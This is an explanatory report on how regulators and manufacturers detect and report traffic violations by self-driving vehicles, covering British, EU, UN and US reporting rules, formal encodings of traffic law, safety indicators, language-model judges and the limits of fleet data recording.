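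The authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for the driving system, must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet this test. The Act mostly protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, so responsibility for infractions moves to the company. The Act does not prescribe a method of monitoring, but a company could hardly ensure continuing compliance without looking for violations. Regulations under the Act can require the company to collect and share particular information. They will set which events it must report and by when, but the government has not yet finished them.

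The ten draft safety principles described earlier mainly guide authorisation, when the minister uses them to assess whether a vehicle can travel safely without a human driver. Breaking a principle is neither an offence nor, by itself, an infraction. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason in front of a cyclist may violate the principle of predictable behaviour while complying with every traffic law.

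Under section 38 of the Act, the government must also monitor vehicles itself. The Secretary of State must have effective and proportionate arrangements for assessing the general performance of authorised vehicles on the road, including how far it is consistent with the principles, and must publish a report every year. Government monitoring suits the principle about disproportionate risk, because a single manufacturer may not have enough data to test it. But because the government doesn't own the cars, it will depend on information from companies, supplemented by reports it can require from police forces and local authorities under the Act. Section 38 does not require it to find any particular share of infractions.

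If a company fails in its duties, ministers can fine it or order it to comply or to put matters right for those affected. They can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. For a company whose business is a driverless fleet, losing the authorisation would be much worse than most fines.

The Act also makes it a criminal offence for companies to give the authorities false or misleading safety information or to withhold information they should have supplied. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured in connection with the risk the company concealed. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. These offences should discourage companies from hiding known patterns of infractions, but they do less about patterns a company hasn't discovered. Companies therefore also need a duty to detect infractions, which will depend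 on the unfinished regulations.

### Defects under US federal law

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the driving software before release. This could change somewhat. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sought public comments in January on the UN text, including its provisions on monitoring after deployment. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to begin putting such a text into national law, in whole or part, but a country that decides it cannot do so only has to tell WP.29 why. For now, manufacturers' main federal duty concerns defects.

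Once a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and must also notify owners. The five days run from that determination, not from the first violation, so the deadline did not cover the sixteen weeks Zoox took to get from its first lane crossing to a recall decision.

If the deadline for reporting a safety defect ran only from the manufacturer's own decision that one exists, a company could avoid it by never deciding. The courts have partly closed this gap. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that the duty arises when a manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists. A company therefore cannot avoid the deadline by leaving reports of a defect unread. But the ruling does not create a general duty to search for defects. A court would ask what the manufacturer should have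 concluded from the evidence it had, and a case would be much easier to win against a company that had kept fifty recordings of the same mistake than against one whose cars had deleted them all.

The number of violations that makes a defect is also uncertain. In a 1975 case over truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, where "significant" means more than trivial. The court was considering metal parts that break, but software can repeat the same error in every car, so a few events may reveal a weakness in the whole fleet. Manufacturers sometimes act on less evidence than a court would need, as Zoox did when it recalled its software after one vehicle entered a fire scene.

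NHTSA also collects early-warning data. Larger manufacturers send it quarterly figures on claims and notices of death and injury, property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field. For passenger cars, companies that produce at least 5,000 vehicles a year must report all of these, while smaller ones report only on deaths. Congress created the system in 2000, after fatal failures of Firestone tires on Ford vehicles, to reveal patterns that no single complaint would show.

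The system works less well for robotaxis. A company that owns its whole fleet has no buyers to make warranty claims. Passengers may complain, but they can't always tell when the car has broken a rule, and nobody is aboard to notice when it drives empty. A manufacturer with a few hundred vehicles is also below the threshold. A quarterly total can show that brake complaints have doubled, but not that cars have started to pull away while a school bus is loading.

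### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA filled part of this gap in 2021 with its Standing General Order, which requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human has to supervise. A crash must be reported only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

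The order has become less demanding over time. Under the current version, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, a company has five days to report a crash in which:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deploys;
- a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- a vehicle has to be towed away, if the car involved had an automated driving system.

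Less severe crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if they cause property damage and at least one of the following is true: the damage will probably exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something rather than being struck. The report is due on the fifteenth of the month after the company receives notice, so a company that learns of a scraped bumper on March 1 has until April 15. If another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, no report is due.

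The reporting deadline runs from when a company "receives notice" of the crash, so the company has a duty to report crashes but not to detect them. The difference is probably small for serious collisions, because injured people, police officers and tow-truck drivers tend to alert the company. It matters more when a car clips a cyclist who rides on, because the company may never receive notice if the on-board software did not register the contact.

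The order does not cover violations that occur without a crash, so it would not have required Zoox to report its lane crossings or Waymo to report the school bus violation in Austin.

NHTSA estimates that in an average year companies will report 5,425 crashes involving automated driving systems, 2,810 of which must be reported within five days, and 3,704 crashes involving Level 2 systems. It assumes each report takes two hours, split between engineers, managers and a lawyer. Under the recent amendments, several companies no longer have to report the same crash, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file monthly. NHTSA calculates that removing such requirements saves 5,639 hours a year. In March 2026 it began seeking approval to continue collecting reports for another three years.

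The savings are reasonable if the purpose is to select serious crashes for investigation, but dropping minor crashes also removes some evidence of why they happen. A $600 bump from behind may be entirely the other driver's fault, but if robotaxis are struck from behind unusually often, they may be braking in ways people don't expect. This pattern would be hard to see from the larger crashes alone.

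### California's notices of noncompliance

California has given police the task of noticing violations. Under its older traffic law, officers ticketed drivers, so they could do little when they stopped a car with nobody in it. A 2024 statute, Assembly Bill 1777, lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 1, 2026, when a car appears to have broken a traffic law while driving itself, whether or not there was a crash.

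The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars. The notice is not a fine, but it gives the department a record that the company did not write, and the department can restrict or suspend a permit.

Unlike federal law, this rule requires reports of harmless violations, but its coverage depends on where police officers are looking. An officer is likely to notice a car that blocks a junction, but much less likely to notice one that passes too close to a cyclist. The notices are a poor basis for estimating how often cars break the law, because a company may receive few of them if its cars drive well or if they drive mostly where there are few police.

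The notices may be more useful as starting points for a manufacturer's own search. Each one identifies an event that the manufacturer can compare with its recordings before searching the fleet for similar events. A manufacturer that had received several similar notices would also find it harder to claim under federal law that it could not have known of a defect. However, California does not require the wider search, and a company could meet the 72-hour deadline every time without investigating why the violations occurred.

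### Should every violation be reportable?

Requiring manufacturers to report every violation they find could close these gaps. Regulators would then see dangerous driving patterns before anyone was hurt, and they could compare companies. For serious violations, the reporting burden need not be prohibitive. At NHTSA's figure of two hours per report, reporting Zoox's 62 lane crossings would have taken 124 hours.

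A requirement to report every violation would cover a car that exceeds a speed limit by one mile an hour for three seconds. A large fleet might do this thousands of times a day, and violations involving school buses would be hard to find among so many reports. Companies would also have a reason to search less, since each discovery would create paperwork and possibly bad publicity. Limiting the duty to known violations makes this worse, because the company that searches most thoroughly appears to have the worst cars.

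It seems better for companies to report minor violations as periodic totals, as in the EU's annual report, and to report only dangerous ones individually. The totals would have to come with the number of occasions on which the violation could have occurred and a description of how the company searched for violations. Otherwise a regulator could not tell whether a low total reflected few violations or poor monitoring. No current regime clearly requires all of this.

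| Regime | Who must look? | What triggers a report? | How fast? | Does a violation without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (due in force January 2027) | Manufacturer | A critical or significant occurrence | In good time, depending on the event | Unclear for a traffic violation with no crash or fault |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | A critical occurrence, or another listed occurrence | Without delay if critical; within a month for some that need a remedy; yearly for the full list | Not as a category, but the yearly report must show compliance with traffic rules |
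| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government, under section 38; the company must ensure continuing compliance | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Yes, if it is a traffic infraction |
| US defect law | Nobody in general, but a manufacturer cannot ignore evidence it has | The manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists | Five working days | Only as evidence of a defect |
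| US early-warning data | Nobody | Claims, complaints and field reports that the manufacturer receives | Quarterly | Only if someone complains or files a field report |
| US Standing General Order | Nobody | Notice of a crash that meets the thresholds | Five days, or the fifteenth of the next month | No |
| California's notices | Nobody, but police may report what they see | A police notice to the manufacturer | 72 hours | Yes |

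## How can a safety principle be turned into a rule that software can check?

A fleet drives too many hours for people to watch, so software has to do most of the searching for violations. Software can compare measurements with limits, but safety principles contain words such as "safely" and "predictable", so someone has to translate each principle into something a machine can measure.

### From a principle to a check

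To turn a safety principle into a rule that software can check, an engineer names a situation in which the principle applies, picks a condition that the machine can measure, sets a threshold and lists the exceptions. The table applies these steps to two principles.

| Step | "Comply with traffic laws" | "Behave in a predictable manner" |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The car approaches a red light | Other road users are close enough to react to the car |
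| Measurable condition | Position of the car's front relative to the stop line | No agreed measure; harsh braking is one candidate |
| Threshold | Any crossing of the line while the light is red | None in law |
| Exceptions | The car had already crossed when the light changed; a police officer waved it on | Braking for a real hazard, and many others |

The column on traffic laws is easy to fill in because other people have already painted a line on the road and defined what a red light means. But the column covers only one law. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits the 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in China's main road traffic regulation into 93 separate provisions.

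Predictability is hard to turn into a measurable condition because it depends on what other people expected a car to do, and no sensor measures that. Engineers can use harsh movement as a substitute. The 25 driving rules in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) include limits of 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration. But a jerk limit would flag a car that brakes hard for a child who runs into the road, as most people would expect it to, and would miss one that surprises other drivers by gliding to a halt at a green light. Signalling is a more direct measure of whether a car makes its intentions clear, but the turn-signal rule in the same rulebook is only advisory and never registers a violation.

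### Where thresholds come from

Traffic law can pose the same problem, because many provisions contain no number. In Germany, drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they are passing. Courts have since set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) applies that figure to cars too, because no other was available.

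Where no court has ruled, engineers can look at how people drive. Yu and colleagues did this for a Chinese provision that lets drivers change lanes only if they do not impede other vehicles. They assumed that a lane change impedes the vehicle behind if it creates a risk of a crash, or if it makes that vehicle brake by more than 0.7 m/s² or leave its usual position in the lane. In 767 usable lane changes from aerial recordings of Chinese highways, the vehicle behind clearly reacted in 33. The researchers then fitted a minimum gap, in metres:

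d = 13.6 − 3.4Δv

Here Δv is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. If both travel at the same speed, the car needs a gap of 13.6 m. If the vehicle behind is 5 m/s faster, it needs 30.6 m. (The formula holds for Δv between −10.7 and 4. Below that range the required gap is 50 m, and above it there is none.)

This threshold missed 8 of the 33 lane changes that had affected someone and flagged 160 that had not, so only 25 of its 185 flags, about one in seven, were correct. A shorter required gap would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same work, used a fixed 14 m gap together with a minimum time to collision. A car that pulled out 20 m ahead of a vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster would have met the 2022 thresholds, but it violates the 2024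 one.

Thresholds based on human driving also permit common bad habits. If most drivers cut in closely and the people behind them have learned to tolerate it, a threshold set from that data will allow it.

A more cautious approach is to let the software leave unclear cases undecided. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which researchers, a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm formalised 111 German rules for highway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote two versions of each, one that safely detects compliance and one that safely detects violations. A company could have a person review any event that satisfies neither version.

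The reactions of other road users also give a partial measure of predictability. If the drivers behind a robotaxi often brake when it changes lanes, it is probably surprising them. But a driver may brake for some other reason, and a surprised cyclist may have no time to react.

### One rule in words and in symbols

Engineers often write the finished rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. It adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until") to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". China's rule on following distance at lower speeds is a simple example. In words, whenever a car is on an expressway at up to 100 km/h with a vehicle ahead in its lane, it must stay at least 50 m behind. In symbols:

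G( (expressway ∧ vehicle ahead ∧ v ≤ 100 km/h) → d ≥ 50 m )

The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", v is the car's speed and d is the gap.

The part before the arrow is the premise, which defines when the rule applies, and the part after it is the conclusion. Esterle and colleagues put exceptions into the premise. Germany generally bans passing on the right on motorways, but not in dense traffic, so their premise for this rule includes "not dense". They defined dense traffic as eight or more other vehicles within 20 m, a definition that does not come from the law.

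The rule's premise also determines the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which a violation could have occurred. In recorded German and Chinese traffic, Esterle and colleagues found that roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. As a share of total driving time, the same violations were close to zero, because lane changes take up so little of that time.

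Some temporal logics only return true or false, but signal temporal logic, which *ScenicRules* (2026) defines formally, also gives a robustness score. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much. For the condition d ≥ 50 m, where d is the following distance, the score at any moment is d − 50. When "and" joins two conditions, the combined score is the lower of the two, and for "always" it is the lowest score in the whole period. If the rule is that d must always be at least 50 m, a car that follows at 60 m for ten minutes but closes to 45 m for one second scores −5 m.

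A manufacturer can use robustness scores to rank violations by severity. But the score does not reflect duration, so a car that followed at 45 m for the whole ten minutes would also get −5 m. Engineers can count a danger only if it lasts for some minimum time, but they may then miss brief, real dangers. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) examines how this minimum affects the share of events its formulas detect. Scores in different units are also hard to combine. Driving 5 km/h too slowly is not equivalent to driving 5 m too close, so someone has to choose a common scale.

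### What happens when the rules run on real traffic

Yu and colleagues applied their rules to recorded trajectories of human-driven vehicles, 53,761 from Chinese highways and 30,953 from four city intersections. The monitor checked each rule only when its premise was true.

| Rule | Cases checked | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 18,017 | 95.06% |
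| Following distance | 18,261 | 15,423 | 84.46% |
| Changing lanes without impeding others | 3,729 | 718 | 19.25% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 1,288 | 9.91% |
| No driving on a lane line for more than 6 seconds | 4,181 | 169 | 4.04% |
| Giving way when turning | 5,467 | 101 | 1.85% |

These figures reflect congestion on the highways rather than speeding by 95% of the drivers. Most vehicles could not leave 50 m in front or reach the minimum speed, which is as high as 110 km/h in the fastest lane of some roads. Esterle and colleagues treat a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of an error in the formula. Here the formula seems to match the law, but it lacks the exception for traffic jams that a sensible police officer would make. A manufacturer that ran this rule on its fleet would get thousands of useless alerts.

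The traffic-light figure includes vehicles that merely stopped on the line. Vehicles ran a red light in 545 cases, or 4.19%. This rate varies greatly by location. In *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of drone recordings from several Chinese cities, it reached 18.06% at one site in Chongqing. To compare its cars with human drivers, a manufacturer therefore needs figures from the same roads.

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. They put a monitor in the boot of each car to check for traffic violations in 15 scenarios, with the cars driving on real roads among virtual vehicles. They found that 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings.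 These figures count systems that committed at least one violation in scenarios meant to provoke them, so they don't show how often such cars break the law in normal traffic. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate, but if they checked only the violations it reported, they would not have noticed any it missed.

### How far behind is far enough?

A fixed gap of 50 m takes no account of how fast the car ahead is moving or how hard each car can brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, calculates the gap from these quantities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rear car must stay far enough back to avoid hitting the front car even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly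 Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the required gap as

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car can manage.

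The terms v_r·ρ and ½·a·ρ² together give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The next term is its stopping distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the rear car responds in 0.5 s and might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s², the required gap is

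7.5 + 0.25 + 256/8 − 225/16 ≈ 25.7 m

If the following car is sure to brake at 6 m/s², the third term becomes 256/12 and the required gap falls to about 15.0 m. A car that follows at 20 m therefore breaks the rule by 5.7 m under the first assumption but meets it with 5 m to spare under the second, even though it drives the same way.

One vehicle in the Chinese recordings was in almost this position, travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the vehicle ahead. Under the 50 m rule, its robustness score would be −30.3 m. Under RSS, if the vehicle ahead was going at about the same speed, whether the following vehicle was too close would depend on how hard it could brake. A manufacturer that chooses the braking figure for its own monitor can make its cars look safer by assuming better brakes, and no single figure is right for both dry asphalt and ice. Anyone who relies on the monitor's results needs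 to know which figure it used.

A short gap is not always the rear car's fault, since another car may have just cut in. Under RSS, such a situation is dangerous and requires a "proper response". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a mathematical study of the model, describes this response as an evasion manoeuvre that the cars must carry out whenever the distance is unsafe. A monitor should therefore also check whether the rear car responded properly once the gap became too short.

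RSS is probably better suited to designing a cautious car than to deciding who has broken the law. In the lane changes that Yu and colleagues analysed, most drivers left less than the RSS distance to the vehicle behind, but few of those vehicles clearly reacted. Yu and colleagues argue that it is hard to blame drivers for departing from such a conservative model unless an incident follows.

### When two rules conflict

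Suppose a van has stopped and is blocking a self-driving car's lane, and the line separating it from the oncoming lane is solid. The car has to follow three rules: do not collide with anyone, do not cross a solid line, and do not hold up traffic without good reason. It has three options:

- wait behind the van, which breaks only the rule against holding up traffic;
- cross the line when the oncoming lane is clear, which breaks only the solid-line rule;
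- cross in front of oncoming traffic, which breaks the solid-line rule and risks a collision.

Suppose something blocks a self-driving car's lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. Crossing breaks one rule and waiting breaks the rule against holding up traffic, so a monitor that checked each rule separately would record a violation either way. Engineers can deal with this by ranking the rules. The car compares its options on the highest rule first and considers a lower rule only if the options tie on every rule above it. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against holding up traffic, the car waits, possibly for hours. If it ranks below, the car crosses once the other lane is clear. Avoiding collisions ranks first in both cases, so the car never crosses in front of oncoming traffic.

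Censi and colleagues introduced such hierarchies, which they called rulebooks, according to Yu and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues later sorted rules into classes of equal importance and ranked the classes, so engineers don't have to decide whether, for example, a turn signal matters more than lane choice.

The ranking is a judgement about which law should give way, and an engineer has no special authority to make it. Sometimes the law settles the matter. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a British rule can include that exception. But laws can also conflict. German law gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but also tells drivers to merge alternately where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make alternate merging an exception to the right of way, so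 two companies could rank these rules differently and both claim to comply.

A monitor should still record the crossing as a violation, along with the higher-ranked rule that justified it. Otherwise, if the car misidentified the vehicle ahead, as in some of Zoox's lane crossings, the monitor would leave out crossings that the company needs to find.

### Indicators for a claim about the whole fleet

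Some principles work better as claims about how often something happens than as rules for every manoeuvre. Engineers can check such claims with safety performance indicators, which are central to UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products. They take a claim from the safety case, choose a quantity that should stay within some limit if the claim is true, and keep measuring it after release.

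Predictability can be checked this way. The claim could be that a robotaxi's lane changes do not disturb other drivers more often than a person's would, and the indicator could be the share of lane changes after which the vehicle behind brakes noticeably or swerves. In the human data from Yu and colleagues, that share was 33 out of 767, or 4.3%, which could serve as a threshold on similar roads if the company selected its lane changes in the same way. If its cars reached 7% over enough lane changes to rule out chance, the claim would no longer hold, though this would not make any particular lane change a violation. The company would then have to change either the software or the argument for releasing it.

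*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of safety case that contains claims, evidence and "defeaters", which are counterarguments that the company must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. An indicator that crosses its threshold is a defeater.

The most relevant quantity may be impossible to measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. Safety engineers would like to know the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian, but a car cannot count the people it does not detect. Schubert and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as estimates of the perception model's uncertainty, together with the weather, the time of day and the car's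 speed. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run several models and measure how much they disagree. This may fail in the worst cases, because models trained on the same images can all miss the same person and so show no disagreement.

### Using a model as the judge

Other principles are hard to express as formulas because nobody can describe what they apply to in measurable terms. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, note that pedestrians vary so much in posture and appearance that engineers cannot define one in terms of pixels. A household robot encounters far more kinds of object than a car does. A formula to protect someone asleep on the floor would need a reliable detector for sleeping people, another for loose hair, and so on for every hazard anyone could think of.

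Developers can instead write the rules in ordinary language and have a language or vision model check the robot's behaviour against them. The model receives the rules and a description or video of an event, and outputs whether the robot broke a rule, which one and why. Developers can measure the model's detection and false alarm rates by testing it on events that people have already judged.

The rules have to describe conduct that the model can detect. Most of the EPSRC principles do not, but a rule such as "stop the brush when a person's hair or clothing is within reach" does.

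Jian and colleagues tested a related skill, recognising which rules apply to a situation. They used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road situations they covered. Without extra training, the model found 95.6% of the correct matches, but only 19.3% of the matches it proposed were right. It often linked provisions that mentioned traffic lights to intersections or pedestrian crossings, even when the text specified neither. After the researchers trained a short additional input for each type of situation, the model found 95.3% of the correct matches, and 76.3% of its proposed matches were right.

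The researchers then asked what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with answers people had prepared.

| Method | Things the car must do | Things the car must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Model with the researchers' full method | 0.733 | 0.772 |

The model had done well on questions from the Chinese driving licence exam. It could therefore apparently recall much of the law but had difficulty identifying when the law applied, which a judge must be able to do. Larger models may well do better, and a word-overlap score penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Still, a manufacturer should not infer from good exam results that a model can recognise violations.

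### Formal rules or judgement?

Checking the same recording against a formal rule always produces the same result. If a regulator thinks that 6 seconds on a lane line is too long, the company can rerun the check with a limit of 4. Software can also check formal rules quickly. In field tests on a commercial self-driving vehicle, the monitor that Yu and colleagues built needed about 1.3 milliseconds per computation.

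Jian and colleagues object that experts have to write formal rules by hand, which is laborious and has to be repeated when the law changes. A formal monitor also detects only the kinds of violation that someone thought to define. Its precision can be misleading because many of its numbers, such as the threshold of eight vehicles for dense traffic, are choices that other engineers might have made differently.

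A model judge can apply a principle as written, including the British benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver, and can take account of circumstances that no one listed in advance. But its verdicts may change with the wording of the instructions or with a new version of the model. If a company replaces its judge and the violation rate halves, it won't know whether the cars improved or the new judge is more lenient unless it runs both judges on the same recordings. The reason the model gives for a verdict may also differ from what produced it.

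It seems best to use formal rules wherever the law or a court supplies a number, and to use model judges mainly to find events that a person should look at. Language models could also derive requirements from the statute, as in Jian and colleagues' system, where the monitor then checks the car's path against those requirements. A lawyer could review a few hundred such requirements before the company uses them, which is far more practical than reviewing a model's verdict on every event in a fleet.

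## What data does a deployed machine send back, and what goes unrecorded?

A deployed machine discards most of what its sensors capture, so the choice of what to save limits which violations anyone can find later. For example, a manufacturer can't check whether its cars followed a rule about following distance unless the cars recorded that distance.

### From the sensor to the analyst

A self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce readings continuously. The car holds the latest readings in temporary storage and overwrites them unless a trigger makes it save them.

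*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes one way to build such a trigger. Software in the car keeps a cache of current sensor readings and vehicle signals, along with values calculated from them. Engineers write the trigger as an expression made up of true-or-false conditions and specify how often the car should check it. If the whole expression is true, the car starts or flags a data collection. A simple trigger might combine "braking harder than 6 m/s²" with "pedestrian within 10 m". The car should also save the seconds before the braking, because they probably contain the cause.

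Besides triggers based on raw signals such as braking, *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic triggers, which respond to something recognisable in the scene, such as a type of object, and error-based triggers, which respond when the system behaves differently from what engineers expected. One error-based method is shadow mode, in which a second version of the software runs without controlling the car, and the car records the moments when the two versions disagree or when the software and a human driver disagree.

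The car then uploads the recording, and the length of the clip can determine what an analyst concludes. On October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. According to The Autopian, the car sent a 14-second video about three minutes later that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise also had a 45-second video that showed the car pulling over.

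Once the data arrive, someone has to find the relevant events in them. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about possible traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla's search for words that might describe a traffic violation returned many unrelated items, and in January it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to process only 10 incidents a week for the more detailed questions that followed.

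### Why a fleet cannot upload everything

Waymo's cars generate more than 426 GB of data per kilometre at 24 km/h, according to a figure Aslam and colleagues quote from another source. That is about 2.8 GB per second. If 3,000 such cars each drove 15 hours a day, they would produce about 460 petabytes (460 million GB) a day. Each car would produce 153,000 GB a day, which would take 34 hours to upload over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so its backlog of data would grow every day.

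The estimate depends heavily on the sensors. The research vehicle that Aslam and colleagues describe generates 33.3 GB per kilometre, which would reduce the fleet's total to about 36 petabytes a day. Each car could upload its daily data in under three hours over the same connection, but the company would still have to store and search the data from the whole fleet.

Most of this data would be of little interest, because rare or dangerous situations make up a small share of driving. Reis and colleagues therefore propose selecting data on the vehicle before recording it, instead of filtering it afterward. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) takes the same approach, keeping segments that are novel, uncertain or critical. However, the company cannot later recover what the car discarded. If it learns in November of a problem with school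 buses, it can search September's driving only for the encounters its cars saved.

Both of these systems select data to train models, not to find violations. A system that favours novelty might discard the hundredth recording of the same kind of illegal lane crossing, because a model may learn little from it that it didn't learn from the first 99. But a manufacturer needs to count every crossing to know how often its cars break the law.

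A compromise is to record a small amount of data all the time and a large amount around triggers. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for Britain's Department for Transport on slow driverless shuttles, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) consider it largely unfeasible to store large volumes of continuous data across a fleet. They recommend a much smaller continuous record of the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, and the type, distance and direction of nearby objects. If each car recorded 50 kilobytes per second, enough for 50 bytes on each of a hundred objects ten times a second, the fleet of 3,000 cars would produce about 8,100 GB a day. The company could then check speeds and following distances for every minute of driving, provided the car had identified the objects correctly.

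### What each kind of record can show

A deployed car may keep several separate records, and each is useful for different questions.

| Record | Typical contents | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder | Speed, braking and steering for a few seconds around an impact | Whether the car or driver braked, and when | Violations without a crash |
| DSSAD | Time-stamped changes between automated and human driving | Who was driving | How well they drove |
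| Telemetry | Position, speed, steering angle, brake state, faults | Speeding and harsh braking | Whether the car had a good reason to brake |
| Log of the software's world model | The objects it detected, their types and predicted paths | Why the software acted as it did | Objects it did not detect |
| Camera and other sensor clips | Images and distance readings | What was on the road | Anything before, after or out of view |
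| Remote assistance log | The car's requests, and staff replies and interventions | When people guided the car | Mistakes the car made without asking for help |

UN rules already require cars with automated lane keeping to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It records events such as switching the system on, a driver overriding the steering, or a request for the driver to take over, and the time of each to within a second. Perren and colleagues recommend also recording the vehicle's location and flagging when it leaves its design limits.

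They also point out that the DSSAD treats the system as either on or off, but a remote worker may be watching and advising while the software keeps control, or driving the vehicle themselves. If the records do not separate these modes, a company could credit its software with a manoeuvre that depended on a person.

Investigators often need to combine records. Braking data alone, for example, cannot establish whether a driver had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers crashes involving Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system. Crash recorders and vehicle logs showed that in 82% of 135 incidents, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA also identified 143 crashes in which a Tesla had hit something in its path, and 109 of them had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.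 In 59 of the 109, it was visible for at least five seconds.

A log of the software's world model can also correct a misleading video. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Perren and colleagues recount that the dashcam footage falsely suggested the car could not have detected her sooner. Federal investigators' reconstruction showed that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified her as a vehicle and failed to predict her path.

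### What the machine does not notice

If the software had never detected Herzberg, a trigger based on her distance from the car could not have fired before the impact. In a near miss, a car that failed to detect the pedestrian would drive on without saving anything. The main weakness of triggers that depend on the machine's own perception is that the failure causing the violation can also prevent the recording.

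Perren and colleagues give an example from a demonstration drive that the driving-technology company Mobileye filmed in Jerusalem. Drone footage shows a bus and a car that are missing from the software's world model in some frames. Without the drone footage, a log of the world model would not have revealed the omission.

Perren and colleagues argue that a vehicle cannot directly detect any of its own traffic infractions, because it should never knowingly break the law. This seems too strong. A car may deliberately cross a solid line to follow a more important rule, and a separate on-board check can find a planning mistake if the car perceived its surroundings correctly. The argument is more convincing for perception failures, where the check and the driving software both miss the same object.

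Limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying FSD crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility, according to the company, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has been investigating these crashes since 2024. Its memo identified nine, up from four when the investigation began, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. In the additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA.

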